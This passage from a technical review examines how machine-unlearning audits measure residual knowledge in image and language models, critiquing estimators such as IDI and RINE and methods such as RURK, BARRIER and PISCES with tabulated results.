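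Jeon and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate that more than half of the information about the forgotten class that training adds to a network's features would be there even without training on that class. On CIFAR-10, a network with random weights had an IDI of −1.281, compared with 0 for the retrained network and 1 for the original. Training with the forgotten class therefore raised the IDI by 2.281, and training without it raised the IDI by 1.281, or 56% as much. On CIFAR-100 the share is 75%.

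A membership attack that reads activations flagged 99.98% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images as training data in the original network. It also flagged 94.9% of them in the retrained network, which had not trained on any of them, so the attack was mostly recognising the class rather than detecting training.

Jeon and colleagues used a retrained network as the standard for their main results. They also tried using other unlearned networks, for companies that don't have a retrained one. The methods stay in the same order, but a score of zero then refers to a different network. When the standard is the network whose last ten layers were retrained, COLA's CIFAR-10 score rises from 0.010 to 0.266, although COLA's network is the same.

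### Splitting information between two language models

Goel and colleagues compare a language model before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, B be the original model's activation for that text and U the unlearned model's. Partial information decomposition splits what B and U together reveal about Y into four parts. If Y is a fair coin toss, each kind of information has a simple example:

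- **Unique to B:** B records the toss and U is unrelated to it.
- **Unique to U:** U records the toss and B is unrelated to it.
- **Redundant:** B and U both record the toss.
- **Synergistic:** B is a second, independent toss, and U records whether the two tosses agree, so only B and U together reveal Y.

The parts satisfy

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant,
I(Y;U) = unique to U + redundant,

and all four add up to I(Y;B,U). These are three equations with four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. Goel and colleagues define the redundant part, which they call residual knowledge. They call the part unique to B unlearned knowledge.

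The RINE estimator trains two logistic regression probes to predict Y, one on B and one on U, which come from the models' final hidden layers. The two probes must agree on the probability for each text. The redundant information is H(Y) minus the lowest average log loss the pair can reach under this constraint. In practice, training penalizes disagreement instead of forbidding it.

Requiring the two probes to agree can hide leakage. Suppose B always records Y correctly and U is wrong one time in ten. An attacker who sees only U is right 90% of the time, and U carries 0.53 bits about Y. But every combination of B and U sometimes occurs, so two probes that always agree must give every text the same probability, which makes the redundant information zero. Penalizing disagreement instead of forbidding it reduces this effect, but the estimate then depends on the size of the penalty. Residual knowledge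 also excludes, by definition, information about Y that is unique to U, even though that is leakage too.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

TOFU is a benchmark of 200 fictitious author profiles, split into a forget set and a retain set. MUSE uses BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter. Goel and colleagues tested five methods on models from three families:

- **Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the forget set.
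- **Gradient difference** also trains on the retain set.
- **NPO and SimNPO** treat the forgotten texts as answers to avoid.
- **RMU** fine-tunes the model with an emphasis on its hidden activations.

The table shows results for Llama with 8 billion parameters. Forget quality measures how closely the outputs match those of a model trained only on the retain set. The other figures are in bits.

| Method | Forget quality, TOFU | Unlearned, TOFU | Residual, TOFU | Unlearned + residual, TOFU | Residual, MUSE |
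|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – | – |

On Gemma and Qwen, the methods ranked in the same order for unlearned and residual knowledge, but not for forget quality. On Llama, SimNPO and RMU had almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much residual knowledge as RMU.

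If half the texts come from the forget set, residual knowledge of 0.41 bits leaves at most 0.59 bits of uncertainty about membership. For a given activation, the best guess is wrong with probability p, the probability of the less likely answer. The uncertainty for that activation, h(p), is at least 2p, so the average error is at most half the remaining uncertainty. Some attacker is therefore right at least 70.5% of the time. The binary form of Fano's inequality limits accuracy to 86%, but only if U carries no more than 0.41 bits. For RMU's 0.08 bits, the corresponding figures are 54% and 66.5%.

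Two patterns in the results suggest caution. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model. All five methods started from the same model, so their totals should match, but for Llama they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The estimates must therefore contain errors as large as many of the differences between methods. Residual knowledge on MUSE is also within 0.01 bits of the TOFU figure for all three models and all five methods, which is surprisingly close for collections of text with so little in common.

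### Membership or topic?

A probe that separates forgotten texts from other texts may be detecting their subject rather than whether the model was trained on them. If the forget set is about Harry Potter and the comparison texts are not, the word "Hogwarts" is enough to tell them apart. A probe would separate them just as well using the activations of a model retrained without the forget set.

Goel and colleagues included a retrained model in their main TOFU experiment. Its residual knowledge was 0.002 bits for Llama and Qwen and 0.003 bits for Gemma, which supports reading the other scores as traces of training. The TOFU texts are all invented author profiles, so a probe can't identify the forget set by general subject, but it could by name. If the probes were trained and tested on texts about the same authors, a probe could learn which names belong to the forget set, and a retrained model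 should then score well above zero. The near-zero result makes sense if the test texts were about authors the probes hadn't been trained on, or if the agreement condition hid the signal.

There is no retrained model for MUSE or for the smaller Llama and Gemma models that Goel and colleagues also tested on TOFU. The scores in these cases could reflect differences between the texts as well as traces of training.

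### Do the scores predict attacks?

Goel and colleagues measured how residual knowledge correlates with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten material. One fine-tunes the model on a few harmless texts. The other, orthogonalization, removes a direction linked to the unlearned model's refusals from its activations. The table shows the correlations, with a leading membership inference method for comparison.

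| Model | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: membership inference | Orthogonalization: residual knowledge | Orthogonalization: membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Residual knowledge was the better predictor every time. But a correlation of 0.45 explains only 20% of the variation in attack success, and one of 0.71 explains 50%. The results also come from a handful of methods and two datasets, so a few especially weak methods could produce much of the correlation.

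The same probes can help a model to decide when to stay silent. If the probes on the original and unlearned models give a query probabilities p₁ and p₂ of concerning forgotten material, its risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂)(1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

The score is high only if both probes are confident and agree. Refusing queries with high scores raised RMU's forget quality on Llama from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. However, calculating p₁ requires running the original model on every query, so the company would have to keep the model that contains the data it was supposed to delete.

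### Why an estimate can't certify removal

InfoNCE and RINE both depend on trained probes, so their results are lower bounds, apart from sampling error. Goel and colleagues consider this an advantage for an audit, since a high score is enough to fail a model. But they also suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could certify unlearning, which a lower bound can't do, especially one from logistic regression on a single layer.

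The IDI also subtracts one lower bound from another, and the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference. If information is harder to extract from the unlearned network's activations than from the retrained network's, the index can be zero or negative even though the unlearned network holds more information.

Using the exact mutual information wouldn't help either, because as long as each activation identifies its input, I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) in all three networks and the IDI becomes zero divided by zero. Jeon and colleagues instead measure usable information, which depends on the layers they train to read the activations.

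An auditor also can't certify large amounts of mutual information from a small sample. McAllester and Stratos proved in 2020 that a lower bound valid for every distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 pairs of identical random numbers. If the numbers are continuous, the mutual information within a pair is infinite. But the pairs could also come from a fixed list of a billion numbers, which limits the information to about 30 bits. A sample from that list contains no repeats at least 95% of the time, and then it looks like a sample from the continuous distribution. A method that is right 95% of the time for every distribution can therefore report more than 30 bits for at most about 10% of samples from the continuous distribution. Certifying 60 bits would take roughly 340 million samples.

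This limit matters when measuring how much of a document an activation contains. It matters less for the two audits, because a yes-or-no label holds at most 1 bit and a successful probe can demonstrate most of that. The audits lack an upper bound on how much information about the label the activations contain. For continuous activations, Hore and Barber's theorem rules out a useful bound without further assumptions.

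### Slightly altered images

Outputs can also reveal traces that ordinary output tests miss. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, add small disturbances to a forgotten image and count how often the unlearned and retrained networks still recognise it. They also use the name residual knowledge, but for the ratio

r = P(unlearned network is right) / P(retrained network is right),

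where the probabilities are over random disturbances up to a chosen size. If the unlearned network recognises 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained one 40, r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned network still knows the area around the image, even if both networks give the same answer for the image itself.

In one experiment, a model had to forget half the images in one CIFAR-10 class. With disturbances of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. On the standard tests in a smaller experiment, the NTK method of Golatkar and colleagues came close to retraining, but its average ratio stayed above 1.

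The retrained network scores exactly 1 because the formula compares it with itself. Two networks retrained with different random seeds would also disagree about some noisy images, so comparing a second retrained network with the first would show how much of the 7% is due to chance.

Hsu and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that such disagreement is inevitable, even after (ε, δ)-certified removal. The theorem assumes that the two networks already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even then, for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it guarantees disagreement with a probability of only about 0.003%, so it doesn't explain the measured rate. Certified removal does cover this attack in one sense, because searching for a revealing disturbance is a computation on the weights, and the (ε, δ) limit applies to the result of any such computation.

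Their remedy, RURK, trains the network on the retain set while raising the loss on disturbed copies of the forgotten images. It kept r close to 1 for small disturbances and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. The network misclassified 14.6% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.5% for the retrained network. An unusually high error rate may cause the Streisand effect.

### BARRIER: a bound on damage

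Activations can also guide changes to the weights. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) find the few directions in which a layer's activations for the forget set vary most. In each direction, they mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the activations. These ranges form a box, inside which the edit may change the layer's response freely. A penalty keeps the response close to the original in two adjacent boxes, one below the ranges and one above.

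Interval arithmetic calculates the largest possible change over a whole box. Suppose the edit changes two weights by 0.1 and −0.2, and the protected box covers values from 2 to 4 in the first direction and from 1 to 3 in the second. The response then changes by at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The method's first theorem limits the squared change anywhere in the box to the sum of the squares of these two extremes, here 0.20. A second theorem extends the limit to activations outside the boxes, but it loosens with distance.

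Both theorems concern damage to retained behaviour, not leakage, so a network left unchanged would satisfy the bound. Miksa and colleagues state that their guarantees don't assess whether the target concept has been removed.

The tighter limit also applies only to activations in the lower box, which must fall below the forget range in every direction at once. All others get the looser limit. If there were ten independent directions and a 20% chance of falling below the range in each, only about one activation in ten million would be in the lower box.

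In one experiment, BARRIER removed a class from a vision transformer. Recognition of that class fell to zero, and test accuracy on the other classes stayed at 90.3%. But the edit changed only the final classification layer. As with head distillation, every activation before that layer stayed the same, so the IDI would be 1 and a new head could recognize the class again.

BARRIER reduced nudity detections in images generated by Stable Diffusion from 743 to 17 over 4,703 prompts. Three attacks designed to recover nude images still succeeded in 14% to 38% of attempts, compared with 90% to 95% on the unedited model.

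### PISCES: editing the directions that store a concept

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use activations to find where a language model stores a concept such as Harry Potter. Their method, PISCES, edits the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold much of its factual knowledge. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum,

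MLP(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where the vectors vᵢ are weights and the numbers aᵢ depend on the input. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Because a layer's output is a sum of the vectors vᵢ, an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also split up the vectors. PISCES then works as follows:

1. Find the features that promote words connected with the concept, and check them by hand.
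2. Select the vectors in which one of these features is strong.
3. Give the feature a negative value in those vectors, rebuild them and put them back into the model.

PISCES edits only some vectors, because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error. The edit is permanent and adds no separate step that someone with the weights could delete.

The table shows averages over eleven concepts, as percentages of the unedited model's performance. ELM and MEMIT are two other editing methods. In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on texts about the concept, after removing any passage that answered a test question.

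| Model and method | Accuracy on the concept | Accuracy on similar topics | Accuracy on the concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 100.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
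| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |

PISCES is more precise than competing methods and usually harder to reverse, but attempts to reverse it still restore half or more of the original accuracy. It can erase only what the autoencoder represents as clear features, and it worked poorly for uranium, where such features were missing. It also doesn't edit the attention layers, which may store some knowledge too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't prove any limit on how much knowledge remains.

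RMU's results are a reason for caution about audits based on probes. It had the lowest residual knowledge score in Goel and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, a model of the same size and family regained 93% of its accuracy after relearning. The tasks differ, since Goel and colleagues removed invented authors added by fine-tuning and Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed concepts learned in pretraining. Still, a low residual knowledge score in one setting doesn't mean that the method makes knowledge hard to recover in another.

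Relearning tests also need a comparison model that had not been trained on text about Harry Potter before fine-tuning. That model would learn something from the fine-tuning texts too, and might then guess some answers correctly. Without it, we can't tell how much of the knowledge measured after relearning was recovered rather than new.
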